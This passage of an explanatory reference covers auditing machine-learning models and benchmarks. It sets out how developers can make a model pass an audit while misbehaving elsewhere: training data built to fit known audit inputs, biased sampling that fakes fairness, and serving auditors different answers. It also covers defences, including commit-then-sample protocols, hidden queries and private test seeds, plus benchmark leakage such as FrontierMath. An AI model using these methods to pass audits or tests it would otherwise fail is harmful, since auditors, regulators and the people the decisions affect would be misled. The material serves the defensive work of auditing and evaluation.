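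In *Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice*, Luck, Franzese-McLaughlin and colleagues (2026) measured how wide this gap can be. Their example is an insurer that uses a model to approve or deny claims. An auditor (the verifier) wants proof that the model is accurate, while the insurer saves money by denying claims. If the insurer knows the audit inputs before it has to commit, it can build training data that makes the model fit those inputs and behave differently on others.

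Requiring proof of proper training does not prevent this. The insurer does train the model by the approved method, but on data it designed for the purpose, so the commitment is genuine and every proof is valid.

Luck and colleagues tried the attack on six public datasets that researchers often use to study fairness, including census, credit and criminal justice records. They usually gave the developer 1,000 audit points and set aside 30% of each dataset as fresh data. In the most extreme case, a model scored over 99% on the audit set and under 30% on fresh samples from the same distribution. The labels had only two values, so random guessing would have scored about 50%. The model did worse than that because it was built to give wrong answers outside the audit set, whereas ordinary overfitting tends to leave a model mediocre on new data.

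The same approach defeated a fairness audit. The auditor checked demographic parity by comparing how often the model gave men and women a favourable prediction. The gap was close to 0 on the audit data but close to 1, the largest possible, on fresh data, where sex almost entirely determined the prediction. In the insurance version, the model denied claims at a normal rate during the audit and nearly all of them afterwards.

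These results are for decision trees, which classify a case through a series of threshold questions. Such a tree can isolate individual data points, and Luck and colleagues prove that their attack works on it. They have no such proof for neural networks, where the effect was weaker. On employment data, the neural networks' average score was 88.8% on the audit set and 69.8% on fresh data. That 19-point gap is still more than enough to make a failing model pass. Luck and colleagues did not test large language models, so the experiment provides little evidence about them.

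They also report that the attack works when the developer knows only part of the audit set. But the score formula at the start of this reference shows that partial knowledge can hide only so much. If the developer knows half of the audit inputs and gets all of those right, it still needs 90% on the other half to reach a 95% pass mark, and that half is in effect a fresh sample.

Luck and colleagues tested whether an auditor could catch the attack by comparing the training data with the audit data, which cryptographers have proposed doing with proofs that expose neither. They tried two standard tests, one for a difference in averages (Welch's t-test) and one for a difference in spread (Levene's test). At the usual 5% significance level, neither test flagged any of the forged datasets, which resembled the audit data more closely than honest training data did. Luck and colleagues also prove that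 the same method can evade a whole family of similar comparisons. Some other test might work, though they think it unlikely.

They then examined nine published schemes for certifying models cryptographically and found six at least partly vulnerable. Three of the six fail if the developer is dishonest. The other three don't specify when the developer sees the audit data, but their designers suggest using public datasets, which would allow the attack. Of the three schemes that resist the attack, one requires the developer to commit to a model before the client reveals the test set, and the other two check the model on customers' own queries after deployment. Luck and colleagues stress that the cryptography in the vulnerable schemes is sound. Each scheme proves a true statement about a particular dataset, but people may mistake it for a statement about the model's behaviour in general.

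This problem also arises outside cryptography. According to Luck and colleagues, when one company audits another's model, the auditor typically discloses the dataset to the developer, and nothing ensures that the developer finished the model before seeing the dataset.

### Commit, sample, prove

Luck and colleagues propose a definition of security based on what an auditor wants to know, which is whether a model has the required property on the whole distribution of inputs. The model should pass if and only if it does, up to a small error that the auditor can calculate. Some error is unavoidable because the auditor sees only a sample.

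For accuracy, let t be the highest error rate the auditor will tolerate and e a margin for sampling error. With t = 5% and e = 2 points, the definition involves three thresholds:

| Purpose | Condition | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The standard a good model meets | True error at most t | 5% |
| The check on the sample | Observed error at most t + e | 7% |
| The guarantee after a pass | True error at most t + 2e | 9% |

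A secure scheme must pass nearly every model that meets the standard and fail nearly every model that falls outside the guarantee. A model with a true error of 8% may pass or fail. The scheme must also stop the developer from changing the model after committing to it, and it must reveal nothing about the model except that it meets the standard.

In the repaired protocol, the developer commits to the model before the auditor draws n independent inputs from the distribution and sends them to the developer. The developer then gives a zero-knowledge proof that the committed model passes the check on those inputs. Luck and colleagues prove that this protocol meets their definition if the commitment scheme and proof system are sound. With 10,000 inputs and a margin of 2 percentage points, the sampling risk of passing a model with an error above 9% is under one in a thousand, as is the risk of failing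 a model with an error of 5% or less.

The repair requires little change to existing schemes, and at least three of the nine could serve as the proof step without redesign. An auditor who can run the model directly, as when its weights are public, doesn't need the zero-knowledge proof.

However, the developer sees the inputs during the audit, so the auditor needs new ones for the next audit, or further cryptography to keep them hidden. The protocol also works only for properties the auditor can check by running the model on inputs. One of the vulnerable schemes certifies differential privacy, a limit on how much a trained model can reveal about any one person in its training data. Differential privacy depends on how the developer trained the model and on what data, so fresh test inputs can't check it. Luck and colleagues leave this case open.

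### How many inputs to draw

The guarantee rests on Hoeffding's inequality, which limits how far the average of a random sample is likely to stray from the true average. Let p be the system's true accuracy and p̂ its accuracy on n independent random inputs. Then

Pr(|p̂ − p| ≥ e) ≤ 2 exp(−2ne²)

To keep the chance of an error this large down to d, the verifier needs 2 exp(−2ne²) ≤ d. Dividing by 2 and taking logarithms gives −2ne² ≤ ln(d/2), and rearranging gives the smallest sufficient sample:

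n = ln(2/d) / (2e²)

For a margin of 3 points at 95% confidence, e = 0.03 and d = 0.05. Then ln(40) is about 3.689, and dividing that by 0.0018 gives about 2,050 inputs.

| Margin, in points | Inputs for 95% confidence | Inputs for 99.9% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 738 | 1,521 |
| 3 | 2,050 | 4,223 |
| 2 | 4,612 | 9,502 |
| 1 | 18,445 | 38,005 |

Halving the margin of error quadruples the number of inputs needed, while raising confidence from 95% to 99.9% only about doubles it. Hoeffding's inequality is cautious because it has to hold for any accuracy and any sample size. The approximation that opinion pollsters use would require about 1,070 inputs instead of 2,050, but it is unreliable when accuracy is close to 0 or 100%. It gave the table of 500 stored answers a margin of zero, whereas Hoeffding's inequality gives about 6 points.

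The inequality applies only if the developer fixed the system before the draw. If the developer fits the system to the sample, the sample is no longer random with respect to that system, and the inequality guarantees nothing, however large n is. This is why the model in the experiment could score over 99% on 1,000 audit points and fail on the rest. Choosing the best of many systems by their scores on one sample causes a milder version of the same problem.

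The inputs must also be independent of one another. A test with ten questions on each of 205 passages has 2,050 questions, but a system that misreads a passage will probably get several of the questions about it wrong. The test then provides less information than 2,050 independent questions would, and possibly not much more than 205 would.

The verifier must also draw inputs from the right distribution, which is harder. The result applies only to the population the inputs came from, so a random sample of last year's claims in one region guarantees nothing about next year's claims in another. For a medical or insurance model, the verifier can at least sample recent cases. But nobody has a list of all the tasks people will give a general-purpose assistant, and a verifier who samples from some collection of tasks learns only about that collection, however large the sample is.

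Small groups also need large samples. Luck and colleagues derive an error bound for demographic parity that depends on the number of people sampled from the smaller group. With a 3-point margin for each group and 95% confidence, their formula requires 2,435 people from the smaller group. If that group makes up 5% of the population, a simple random draw would need nearly 49,000 people to include that many, so sampling each group separately takes far fewer people.

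Rare failures require the largest samples. If a system fails on a share p of inputs, the chance that n random draws miss every failure is (1 − p)^n, which is the lookup formula with 1 − p as the coverage. That chance falls to 5% when n is about 3/p. A verifier who wants 95% confidence that failures are rarer than 1 in 10,000 therefore needs about 30,000 inputs without a single failure. For one in a million, the verifier needs about 3 million, and a sample of 2,050 would miss such failures 99.8% of the time. A developer can hide bad behaviour by confining it to inputs that ordinary use almost never produces. Random sampling is a poor way to find such behaviour, so a verifier who suspects particular kinds of input should test those separately and report the results apart from the overall score.

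## Auditing when the evaluated party supplies the data

An auditor can draw inputs at random only from a complete list, and the company under audit often holds that list. To find out whether a bank, an employer or an insurer treats groups of people alike, the auditor needs its past applications and the decisions it made on them. In a typical audit the company hands over only part of this data, and that part can misrepresent the whole even if every record in it is genuine.

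### Demographic parity and how to fake it

Demographic parity requires equal rates of favourable decisions for two groups, and the size of a violation is the difference between the rates:

gap = |P(favourable | group A) − P(favourable | group B)|

Suppose a lender has decided 200 applications, 100 from men and 100 from women. It approved 60% of the men and 40% of the women, a gap of 20 points. It then gives the auditor 160 records, leaving out 20 approved men and 20 refused women.

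| Group | All records (approved / refused) | Approval rate | Records handed over (approved / refused) | Approval rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Men | 60 / 40 | 60% | 40 / 40 | 50% |
| Women | 40 / 60 | 40% | 40 / 40 | 50% |

The gap is now zero, although the auditor has 80% of the data and none of it is forged.

Regulators often use the disparate impact ratio, which is the lower rate divided by the higher one. US guidelines on hiring set a common threshold of 0.8. The lender's true ratio is 40/60, or 0.67, so it fails. To pass, it needs to omit only 17 refused women from the data. This raises the women's approval rate to 40/83 and the ratio to 0.803, and the auditor still sees more than 90% of the records.

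Neither measure considers whether the applicants could repay, so a gap calls for further investigation and does not by itself prove discrimination.

### Hiding the selection

An auditor who knows roughly what incomes or ages to expect may notice a selection this crude. For example, if approved men have higher incomes than refused ones, dropping 20 approved men makes the men in the sample poorer, on average, than the lender's real male applicants.

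Fukuchi, Hara and Maehara (2019), in *Faking Fairness via Stealthily Biased Sampling*, showed how a company could remove such traces:

1. It sorts its records into four bins by group and decision.
2. It sets the number to take from each bin so that both groups have the same approval rate.
3. Within those numbers, it picks the records that make the sample resemble the full data as closely as possible.

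They measured resemblance by the Wasserstein distance, which is the least total movement needed to turn one set of points into another. Minimising it is a standard optimisation problem that a computer solves in seconds for a few thousand records. In effect, the method swaps similar records. To lower the men's approval rate, it drops men whose income was just high enough for a loan and adds men whose income was just too low. This changes the approval rate considerably but barely alters the distribution of incomes.

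In the first experiment, a simulated lender with a 20-point gap published 200 of its 1,000 records. A detector, meaning someone trying to expose the fraud, had an independent sample of 200 people from the same population and knew that income was the only feature that mattered, which a real detector would not know. It compared incomes in the two samples, overall and within each group, using the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which measures the largest difference between two cumulative distributions. Fukuchi and colleagues set the test to give false alarms 5% of the time. When the lender aimed for a 60% approval rate in both groups, the published gap was under 10 points, and the test flagged the lender's samples about 5% of the time, no more often than it would flag honest ones. Picking records at random within each bin also reduced the gap, but the tests within each group flagged those samples more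 often.

Two experiments with real records gave similar results. In the first, the published sample was 2,000 of 4,000 records from COMPAS, a software tool that scores criminal defendants on their risk of reoffending. In the second, it was 2,000 of 20,000 decisions that a classifier had made on the Adult dataset of US census records. With a suitable approval rate, the published COMPAS sample was as close to a separate reference sample as an honest random sample would have been.

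The detector in the loan experiment lacked only the lender's decisions on the people in its own sample. With those decisions, it could have calculated the gap directly and ignored the lender's sample. So an auditor gains little from knowing what the applicants are like without also knowing how the company treated them.

### What statistical tests miss

Lafargue, Laurindo Monteiro and colleagues (2025), in *Exposing the Illusion of Fairness*, gave the detector much more information. A supervisory authority can see the company's full dataset, including its decisions, and applies seven statistical tests to check whether the sample is representative. They also gave the company more freedom, letting it select records, alter them slightly, change the recorded group or decision, or replace some records with copies of others. All of these are forms of distributional manipulation, because they change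 the distribution of the data that the auditor sees.

The tests miss different kinds of manipulation. Those based on the Wasserstein distance measure how far records have moved, so a sample with many small alterations can pass. Those based on the Kullback–Leibler divergence compare how often each exact combination of values occurs. This divergence becomes infinite if the sample contains a record that the original data does not, so these tests easily caught altered records. The most successful manipulations used only real records and changed how often each one appeared. Lafargue and colleagues therefore recommend combining tests, although some manipulated samples passed all seven.

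For each of seven datasets, they looked for the highest disparate impact ratio that a sample could show without failing any test. The Adult dataset had 5,000 records and the others 20,000.

| Decision the model makes | True ratio | Best undetected, 10% sample | Best undetected, 20% sample |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 0.67 | 0.95 | 0.84 |
| Travel time to work | 0.69 | 0.85 | 0.80 |
| Bank account fraud | 0.35 | 1.00 | 0.80 |
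| Income (Adult) | 0.30 | 0.54 | 0.42 |
| Mobility | 0.45 | 0.53 | 0.50 |
| Employment | 0.30 | 0.37 | 0.36 |
| Public coverage | 0.32 | 0.35 | No improvement |

In four of the seven cases, no undetected sample came near the 0.8 threshold, so the tests are a real obstacle for a company with a large disparity to hide. They failed on income and travel time, where the true ratio was already fairly close to 0.8, and on bank fraud, where positive decisions were very rare. Only about 1% of the fraud records were positive, so a sample of 2,000 contains about 20 positives, and moving a few between groups changes the ratio substantially. When positive decisions are rare, an auditor should require a minimum number of them in the sample.

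Doubling the sample lowered the best undetected ratio in every dataset. A manipulated sample has to pass for a random one, and random samples vary less as they get larger. With 100 people in each group and approval rates near 50%, the gap in a random sample typically differs from the true gap by about 7 points. With 1,000 in each group, it typically differs by about 2 points, so the company can hide only a distortion of roughly that size. The pattern also held in a test on photographs with a true ratio of about 0.35, where 10% samples could usually reach 0.95 or more without detection, but no 20% sample reached 0.7.

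The company in these experiments could also draw many samples and submit the best one. When it found an undetected sample that improved the ratio, it took a median of four tries. A representativeness test assumes a single draw, so it offers much less protection if the company can run the test privately and discard the samples that fail.

The results also qualify the earlier finding on stealthily biased sampling. Lafargue and colleagues used that method to generate 10,000 samples from the Adult data, and only five passed all seven tests. Their tests took the decisions into account, which the detector in the loan experiment could not do. Lafargue and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison puts the older method at a disadvantage because it is designed for complete parity, while a company trying to avoid detection would need only enough parity to pass.

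An authority that has the full data can calculate the true ratio without a test. It can still use the tests to check whether the company submitted a misleading sample, which may itself be an offence.

### Answers that depend on who is asking

An auditor could instead send test applications to the company's system and record the answers. But regulators often have to announce an audit and often work through an interface that the company built for them. The company then knows which queries come from the auditor and can answer them with a different model from the one it uses for customers.

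Very few false answers may be enough. If one group has 200 people in the audit, changing one person's answer moves that group's rate by half a point. In general, to bring a gap of g down to a tolerance of t, a company has to change at least

(g − t) × (size of the smaller group)

answers. Godinot, Azogagh and colleagues (2026), in *Manipulation-Proof Oblivious Audits against Deceptive Model Providers*, give the example of an audit with 400 queries, split equally between two groups, in which two false answers hide a gap of one point.

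Garcia Bourrée, Le Merrer and colleagues (2023) prove in *Leveraging Imperfect Sources to Detect Fairwashing in Black-Box Auditing* that an auditor with a single interface cannot detect a company that manipulates its answers to appear fair. The company knows the queries and the fairness measure, so it can work out answers that pass. A fair and honest company could have given the same answers. The auditor has only those answers, so it cannot tell the two apart, even by asking more questions through the same interface.

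Volkswagen similarly installed software in certain diesel models that detected an emissions test and turned the full emissions controls on only during the test, according to *Learn About Volkswagen Violations*, from the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA). The cars met the standard in the laboratory, but in normal driving they emitted nitrogen oxides at up to 40 times the permitted level. Regulators uncovered the software after independent analysis, according to DieselNet's *US EPA, California notify Volkswagen of Clean Air Act violations*. The EPA then told manufacturers that it would add checks for such devices. NACS's *EPA Will Road Test All New Vehicles to Check Emissions* (2015) reports that the agency would also no longer rely exclusively on laboratory tests.

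A company can also answer the audit honestly and change its model afterwards. Verma, Manisha and Gujar (2026), in *Fairness Auditing*, calculate how much room this leaves if the new model only has to agree with the old one on the records that the auditor inspected. Let N be the number of people whose decisions the company could reverse to widen the gap, and B the number of records inspected. Even if the auditor chooses those records as well as possible, the company can widen the gap by at least

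(N − B) / (size of the larger group)

For the lender with 200 applications, N is 80 (the 40 refused men and the 40 approved women). After an audit of 20 records, the lender could widen its gap by 60 points, from 20 to 80. This is a worst case because it assumes a model that can give any answer to any applicant. In experiments with ordinary classifiers, the increase was smaller, and larger audits reduced it but did not eliminate it. Committing to a model before the audit prevents an undisclosed swap if someone later checks that the live answers come from that model.

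### Comparing the answers with a second source

An auditor can get around a doctored interface by collecting answers from a source the company does not control, or in a way the company cannot recognise as an audit. The company's public service is often enough, if the auditor uses it as an ordinary customer would. Garcia Bourrée and colleagues suggest that the auditor change network addresses and imitate normal behaviour to avoid being detected there.

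The two sources rarely match exactly. For example, a hiring company's audit interface might have a field for gender, while its public portal accepts only a CV. The auditor can guess gender from first names, but some guesses will be wrong. In the experiment, a simple rule based on the endings of French names was right 94.2% of the time. With 127 comparisons, an honest company would therefore produce about seven mismatches through wrong guesses alone. The auditor flags the company only if there are more mismatches than that error rate can explain.

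Garcia Bourrée and colleagues tried this on a simulated company whose model had a disparate impact ratio of 0.24. The company could appear to reach 0.8 by turning about 32% of women's refusals into approvals on the audit interface. An auditor who spent 127 of 750 queries on comparisons caught the manipulation 70% of the time. With about 340 comparisons, the auditor caught it 100% of the time but had fewer queries left to estimate the ratio.

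The auditor must get the error rate of the name rule's guesses from an independent source, such as a census. If the company could persuade the auditor that the rule fails 20% of the time, the auditor would expect about 25 mismatches in 127 comparisons and would mistake a good deal of falsification for ordinary error.

When no second interface exists, an auditor can compare the company's answers with a labelled dataset of its own, such as applications for which the auditor already knows a reasonable decision. An honest company's answers should mostly agree with these labels. *Robust ML Auditing using Prior Knowledge* (Garcia Bourrée, Godinot et al., 2025) shows that this works only if the dataset is private. A company that knows the dataset can choose answers that are fair and close enough to the labels to look honest, so well-known public datasets are poor references.

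### Hiding which records the auditor inspects

Meta's public library of advertisements shows what can happen when a company sees an auditor's queries. According to a 2025 Reuters report that Godinot and colleagues cite, Meta tracked the search terms that Japanese regulators were using to look for scam advertisements. It then ran the same searches and deleted the scam advertisements it found, without screening advertisements systematically.

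Godinot and colleagues published a protocol in August 2026 that keeps the queries hidden:

1. The company and the auditor agree on a large set of candidate records.
2. The company runs its model on all of them and commits to the resulting table of answers.
3. The auditor draws a random sample of the records and retrieves only those answers, without the company learning which ones.

The last step uses private information retrieval. To request the fifth answer, the auditor writes a list of zeros with a 1 in fifth place, encrypts it and sends it to the company. The company multiplies the encrypted list by its table and returns a result that only the auditor can decrypt. Because the list is encrypted and the calculation uses every row, the company cannot tell which answer the auditor requested. A further proof confirms that the answers came from the committed table. Retrieval from a 128-kilobyte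 table, enough for about a million yes-or-no answers, took about a millisecond.

The company can still falsify answers in the table before committing to it, so the auditor also includes some check queries whose true answers it already knows from elsewhere. If the company has falsified a share f of the answers, and fails to recognise each check query with probability q, then k check queries expose it with probability

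1 − (1 − qf)^k

Godinot and colleagues applied their formulas to models trained on real data. The company wanted to hide half of its gap, the auditor had 50 check queries, and the candidate set was twice the size of the audit sample.

| Data and groups compared | False answers needed, ordinary audit | False answers needed, hidden audit | Detection, ordinary audit | Detection, hidden audit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
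| COMPAS, by race | 39 | 156 | 67.9% | 90.0% |
| COMPAS, by gender | 20 | 79 | 44.0% | 68.4% |
| Credit-card default, by gender | 38 | 152 | 20.2% | 36.4% |
| Hate speech, by language | 7 | 26 | 1.5% | 2.8% |

The number of false answers roughly quadrupled, but detection depends on their share of the table, which only doubled. The share doubled because the company no longer knew which records would count. It could pass an ordinary audit by removing half the gap, but to be reasonably sure of passing on an unknown sample, it had to remove all of it.

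Godinot and colleagues call the protocol a proof of concept. The company knows the candidate set, so it can still falsify answers throughout it. If one group is small, the company needs only a few false answers, and the auditor will probably miss them. The smaller group made up only 8% of the hate speech data, which helps explain the very low detection rates on that data. If the candidate set does not represent the company's real customers, passing the audit is weak evidence of how the company treats them. Running the whole model on encrypted queries would remove the need for a shared candidate set, but it is still slow and often requires changes to the model.

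### What an auditor should demand

The best safeguard is for the auditor to get the full set of records. Demographic parity depends on only two facts about each application, the applicant's group and the decision. A company can disclose those two columns for everyone without names, incomes or medical details, and the auditor can then calculate the gap with no sampling error. The auditor can check that the entries are true by comparing a random sample with the original files. If 5% of the entries were false, a sample of 100 would miss all of them only about 0.6% of the time. This check would not reveal applications missing from the list, so the auditor should also compare the total with an outside figure, such as the number of loans in the company's accounts.

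If the company will release only a sample, the auditor should draw it. The company numbers its records and commits to the list before the auditor picks numbers at random. This prevents the company from selectively omitting records from the sample or privately drawing samples until it gets a favorable one.

The auditor also needs the right to request more samples, because the first may be inconclusive. *Sequential Fairness Auditing with Limited Output Access* (2026) applies this idea in a procedure that shuffles the available records and examines them one at a time until the evidence crosses a boundary or the records run out. The number of people from each group determines how quickly the evidence builds up.

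Any minimum sample size should apply to the smaller group, on which Luck and colleagues' error bound also depends. For an acceptable error e in the gap and an acceptable chance d of exceeding it, the bound that Godinot and colleagues use requires

n = 2 ln(4/d) / e²

people from the smaller group. For an error of 5 points at 95% confidence this comes to 3,506 people, and for 10 points to 877. These figures hold only for random samples. If the company chose the records, no sample short of the whole can guarantee the result.

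An independent reference for the population, such as a census or a survey, helps auditors detect a clumsy selection or an incomplete list. The loan experiment showed that they cannot detect a careful selection this way unless the reference includes the company's decisions. Auditors could obtain some of those decisions by asking a random sample of applicants how the company had treated them.

Companies have legitimate reasons to resist some of these demands. Detailed records can identify people, and a large collection of applications with their answers can help a competitor copy a model. Both concerns justify limiting what the auditor sees and where. The company could let the auditor inspect complete files only on its own premises, or use private retrieval, which discloses no more answers than an ordinary audit of the same size. Lafargue and colleagues assume that the auditor sees a sample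 and a supervisory authority can see everything. None of these arrangements requires the company to choose the sample, so privacy and trade secrecy are weak grounds for letting it do so.

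## Building a held-out test set and keeping it secret

A lender's auditor can draw a random sample from existing loan applications, but a verifier testing a general-purpose AI system has no such list. Any question taken from the internet may also already be in the system's training data. The verifier therefore needs a held-out set, and there are four main ways to get one.

| Source of the inputs | Main cost | How they leak | How long they last |
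|---|---|---|---|
| Experts write new items, which the verifier keeps private | Expert time to write and check them | Through funders, writers or the developer's own servers | Until they leak or systems solve nearly all of them |
| The verifier collects material published after the developer fixed the system | Constant collection and checking | New material repeats old material | Until developers train on newer data |
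| The verifier asks about events that have not happened, or problems nobody has solved | Waiting for outcomes, or expert selection | The answer becomes public | Until someone knows the answer |
| A program generates items from a template and a private seed | Building and testing the program | The seed gets out, or someone publishes the responses | One round per seed |

### Private, dated and unanswered questions

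FrontierMath, a benchmark of 338 difficult mathematics problems, gives an idea of how much work it takes to write a private test set. Expert mathematicians wrote and vetted the problems for the research organisation Epoch AI, and only 12 of the problems are public. The benchmark has a base set, called Tiers 1–3, and a smaller set of harder problems, called Tier 4. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*, a typical FrontierMath problem takes a researcher in the right field several hours to solve, and the hardest take days.

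Secrecy doesn't stop a benchmark from becoming too easy. systems-analysis.ru's *FrontierMath* reports that none of the six systems tested on an early version in 2024 solved 2% of it, and that by July 2026 the leading models were solving nearly 90% of the base set. Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, studied 60 benchmarks and found that nearly half had saturated, meaning that their scores no longer reliably distinguished the best models. Private benchmarks did not saturate measurably more slowly than public ones. But only 4 of the 60 were private, and a benchmark can saturate because models have improved, so the study is weak evidence on whether secrecy prevents inflated scores.

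A verifier using dated material finds out when the developer stopped training and takes only items that appeared later. Truong, Wang and colleagues note in *Strategic Evaluation* that LiveBench, for example, replaces tasks monthly using recent sources. A recent date does not guarantee a new question, since last week's exam may reuse one from ten years ago. Frequent replacement also makes it hard to compare a model tested in March with one tested in September, because they answered different questions.

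First Proof (2026), a project that tests AI on research mathematics, uses each question only once. In October 2026 it gave each of five systems 24 hours to solve ten problems, and completed all the testing within four days. Thirty experts graded the solutions, and on 14 October the project published everything, including the problems, the human solutions and the referees' reports. Outsiders can therefore check the whole test, but the next batch, due in January 2027, needs new problems. Questions that take this much work also tend to be few. The best system solved nine out of ten, which is consistent with a true success rate from about 55% to nearly 100%.

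Questions about future events offer stronger protection, because nobody can leak an answer that does not exist yet. The verifier records the system's forecasts, waits, and scores them against what happened. Apart from the wait, the main drawback is that averaging out luck takes many questions. Suppose the score is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 if the event happens, 0 if it doesn't), so lower is better. If 100 independent events each have an 80% chance of happening, a system that always says 70% will beat one that always says 80% about 9% of the time. Once the outcomes are public, the questions no longer offer this protection.

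Unsolved problems work in a similar way. In *FrontierMath Erdős*, Adamczewski and Bloom selected 68 mathematical problems that were open as of August 2026 and asked AI systems to prove or disprove them in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. With a budget of $300 per problem, one of the five systems scored 3% and the others scored zero. Adamczewski and Bloom acknowledge that this design does not rule out contamination, since part or all of a solution may already be in the literature unnoticed. This has happened with problems whose answers were private rather than unknown. Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* describes how a model from the AI company OpenAI solved a Tier 4 problem, apparently by finding a 2011 preprint that the problem's author had not known of and that let the model skip much of the intended work.

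### Generating cases from a private seed

A program can produce new test items much more cheaply than experts can. A simple example is a test of Caesar ciphers, which shift every letter of a text by the same number of places. *Towards Contamination Resistant Benchmarks* (2025) proposes this test because it can use unlimited texts, so a model is unlikely to have memorised them. However, it measures only skill at Caesar ciphers.

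*Power Systems Agent Benchmark* (Trashchenkov, 2026) applies the method to 41 types of task in electric power engineering, each with one public case. In a short-circuit task, for example, the agent receives the voltage and other electrical properties of a small network and calculates the largest and smallest currents that a fault could cause. A held-out case asks for the same calculation on a network with different numbers, so the agent cannot reuse the answer from the public case.

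The generator makes a held-out case in four steps:

1. It takes the public case and redraws its numerical content at random, using a private seed, which is a number that determines all the random choices.
2. A reference solver, a program written for that type of task, solves the new case.
3. The evaluator, which is the grading program, confirms that the solution breaks none of the physical or operating limits.
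4. The generator makes small changes to the solution. If any of them scores higher, it rejects the case.

When a case fails a check, the generator draws another. The last step guards against a poor reference solution, which would let mediocre answers earn full marks because the evaluator scores every response relative to the reference. This check is only partial because it can miss a better solution that looks very different from the reference.

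Anyone can inspect this method because only the seed has to be secret. Outsiders can read the generator and run it with their own seeds to see what kinds of cases it produces and how hard they are, but without the operator's seed they can't tell which cases an agent will get. Encryption similarly uses a public method and a secret key. Like a key, the seed must be too long to guess.

The same seed always produces the same cases, so an operator can reveal it after a round and let anyone regenerate the whole test. If the operator had committed to the seed beforehand, revealing it would also show that the operator had not tried several seeds and kept the one that suited a favourite agent. Before revealing the seed, Trashchenkov publishes only the totals for each run, because an agent's response to a case, or the evaluator's comments on it, would give away the answer. The next round needs a new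 seed once the old one is public.

To check that the generator produced enough variety, Trashchenkov drew eight cases of each type. The reference solvers solved all 328, and for 40 of the 41 types all eight cases were different. The exception was a task to locate a fault on a small network, which had so few possible fault locations that the eight draws gave only four distinct cases. A developer could easily store all the answers to a task like this, even if the operator keeps the seed secret.

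In June 2026, three agents averaged 0.95 to 0.97 on the public cases and 0.97 to 1.00 on the held-out ones. Memorising the public cases would have produced higher scores on those cases instead. But the benchmark was new, so the agents had had little chance to memorise them. Trashchenkov presents the generator as protection for when models will have trained on the public cases.

The private seed hides the numbers but not the method for solving the tasks. The public repository includes the reference solvers, so a developer that stored those 41 programs could solve every held-out case without storing any answers. A verifier would need some unpublished task types to rule that out.

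### What a developer receives when its model is tested

Many commercial developers keep their models on their own servers, so a verifier tests them by sending questions over the internet. The developer's servers then receive the full text of every question, any attached files and, if an agent is using tools, usually the results those tools return. The verifier can keep the answer key, but the developer's staff or a later model could work out the answers to many of the questions.

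Truong, Wang and colleagues point out in *Public AI Benchmarks Are Broken, But Are Private Benchmarks the Answer?* that AI tests are harder to protect than school exams. Students who sit the SAT, the US college admissions test, forget most of the questions, whereas a developer can log every one and may train on the logs, even by accident. A verifier can therefore be certain that a private item is new to a developer only the first time the developer's servers receive it. A verifier who expects to test several models from one company can divide the items into batches and use a new batch for each major release.

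The safest arrangement is for the developer to send the model to the verifier. NIST runs its face recognition tests this way, on data it often keeps secret even after the test ends.

If a developer refuses to hand over its weights, secure hardware could keep both the weights and the test questions secret. Some processors can run a program in an enclave, a protected area that even the machine's owner is not supposed to be able to read, and can produce a signed statement of which program is running there. The developer would send its encrypted model to the enclave, the verifier would send the encrypted questions, and a program that both had inspected would release only the score. Both sides would have to trust the chip's manufacturer, and researchers have broken into enclaves before. The program would also have to avoid leaking either secret by less obvious routes, such as error messages and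 logs.

A contract is cheaper, and can forbid a developer to keep the questions or train on them, set a date for deletion and give the verifier a right to inspect the logs. Without that right, the verifier has little chance of noticing a breach. The contract also needs to forbid using the questions to choose between versions of a model, because that can raise the developer's score even without training on them.

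### OpenAI's access to FrontierMath

Epoch AI announced FrontierMath in November 2024, when the best models could solve almost none of its problems. In December, OpenAI reported that its model o3 had solved about 25% of a 180-problem version. Many readers and many of the mathematicians who had written the problems did not know that OpenAI had paid for the benchmark. *OpenAI quietly funded independent math benchmark before setting record with o3*, an article in The Decoder, reports that the company had also received many of the problems and solutions before it announced the result.

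In January 2025, after the LessWrong post *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI* drew attention to the funding, Epoch AI set out the terms in *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark*. Epoch AI said that OpenAI had commissioned 300 problems and owned them. Epoch AI could test any company's models on them and publish the results, but it needed OpenAI's written permission to show the problems to anyone else. It had also needed permission to disclose OpenAI's involvement, which it received only shortly before the o3 announcement. Epoch AI admitted that it should have been more open with the mathematicians.

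Epoch AI also said that OpenAI had verbally agreed not to train on the material. There is no evidence that OpenAI broke the agreement, but outsiders had no way to check. The agreement as Epoch AI described it didn't mention other uses, such as comparing versions of a model.

The more useful response was a holdout of 50 problems, for which OpenAI would receive the statements but not the solutions. Epoch AI was still finalising this set in January, so it could not have used it to check the o3 result in December. The holdout eventually grew to 53 problems. By the time Epoch AI tested GPT-5.4, the access was as follows:

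| Private problems in version 1 | OpenAI had the statement and solution | OpenAI had only the statement | OpenAI had neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tiers 1–3 (290 problems) | 237 | 53 | 0 |
| Tier 4 (48 problems) | 28 | 0 | 20 |

Withholding only the solutions is weaker protection, because a company with enough money can hire mathematicians to solve 53 problems. The Tier 4 holdout is stronger in principle because its 20 problem statements are also withheld. However, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4* describes testing GPT-5 Pro through OpenAI's web application and then its programming interface, both of which send the statements to OpenAI's servers. After such a test, the statements' secrecy depends on what OpenAI does with its logs.

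A holdout lets the verifier compare a model's scores on problems the developer had with its scores on problems the developer did not have. In Tiers 1–3, GPT-5.4 Pro solved 52% of the problems whose solutions OpenAI had and 42% of the holdout. In Tier 4, it solved 25% and 55%. Epoch AI reports that neither difference is statistically significant. This is mildly reassuring, but the holdouts are too small to show whether OpenAI's access raised the scores. The Tiers 1–3 holdout has only 53 problems, so the 10-point difference has a margin of error of about 15 points. Even if the two groups of problems were equally hard, the data would be consistent with no advantage or with one of more than 20 points. A verifier who wants to make this comparison should use a holdout several times larger.

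The current version dates from June 2026, and OpenAI still has exclusive access to a subset of it. The counts for version 1 do not apply exactly to the current version, because Epoch AI has since removed 12 problems.

Epoch AI chose different terms for a newer benchmark, FrontierMath: Open Problems, which consists of unsolved problems whose solutions a program can check. Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath* says that the company is the sole owner and that anyone can buy access to the checking programs. As of July 2026, only OpenAI had done so. A buyer has the advantage of testing as many attempts as it likes, but it gets no answers because nobody knows them. Epoch AI retires each problem once an AI system solves it.

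### Errors that outsiders can't see

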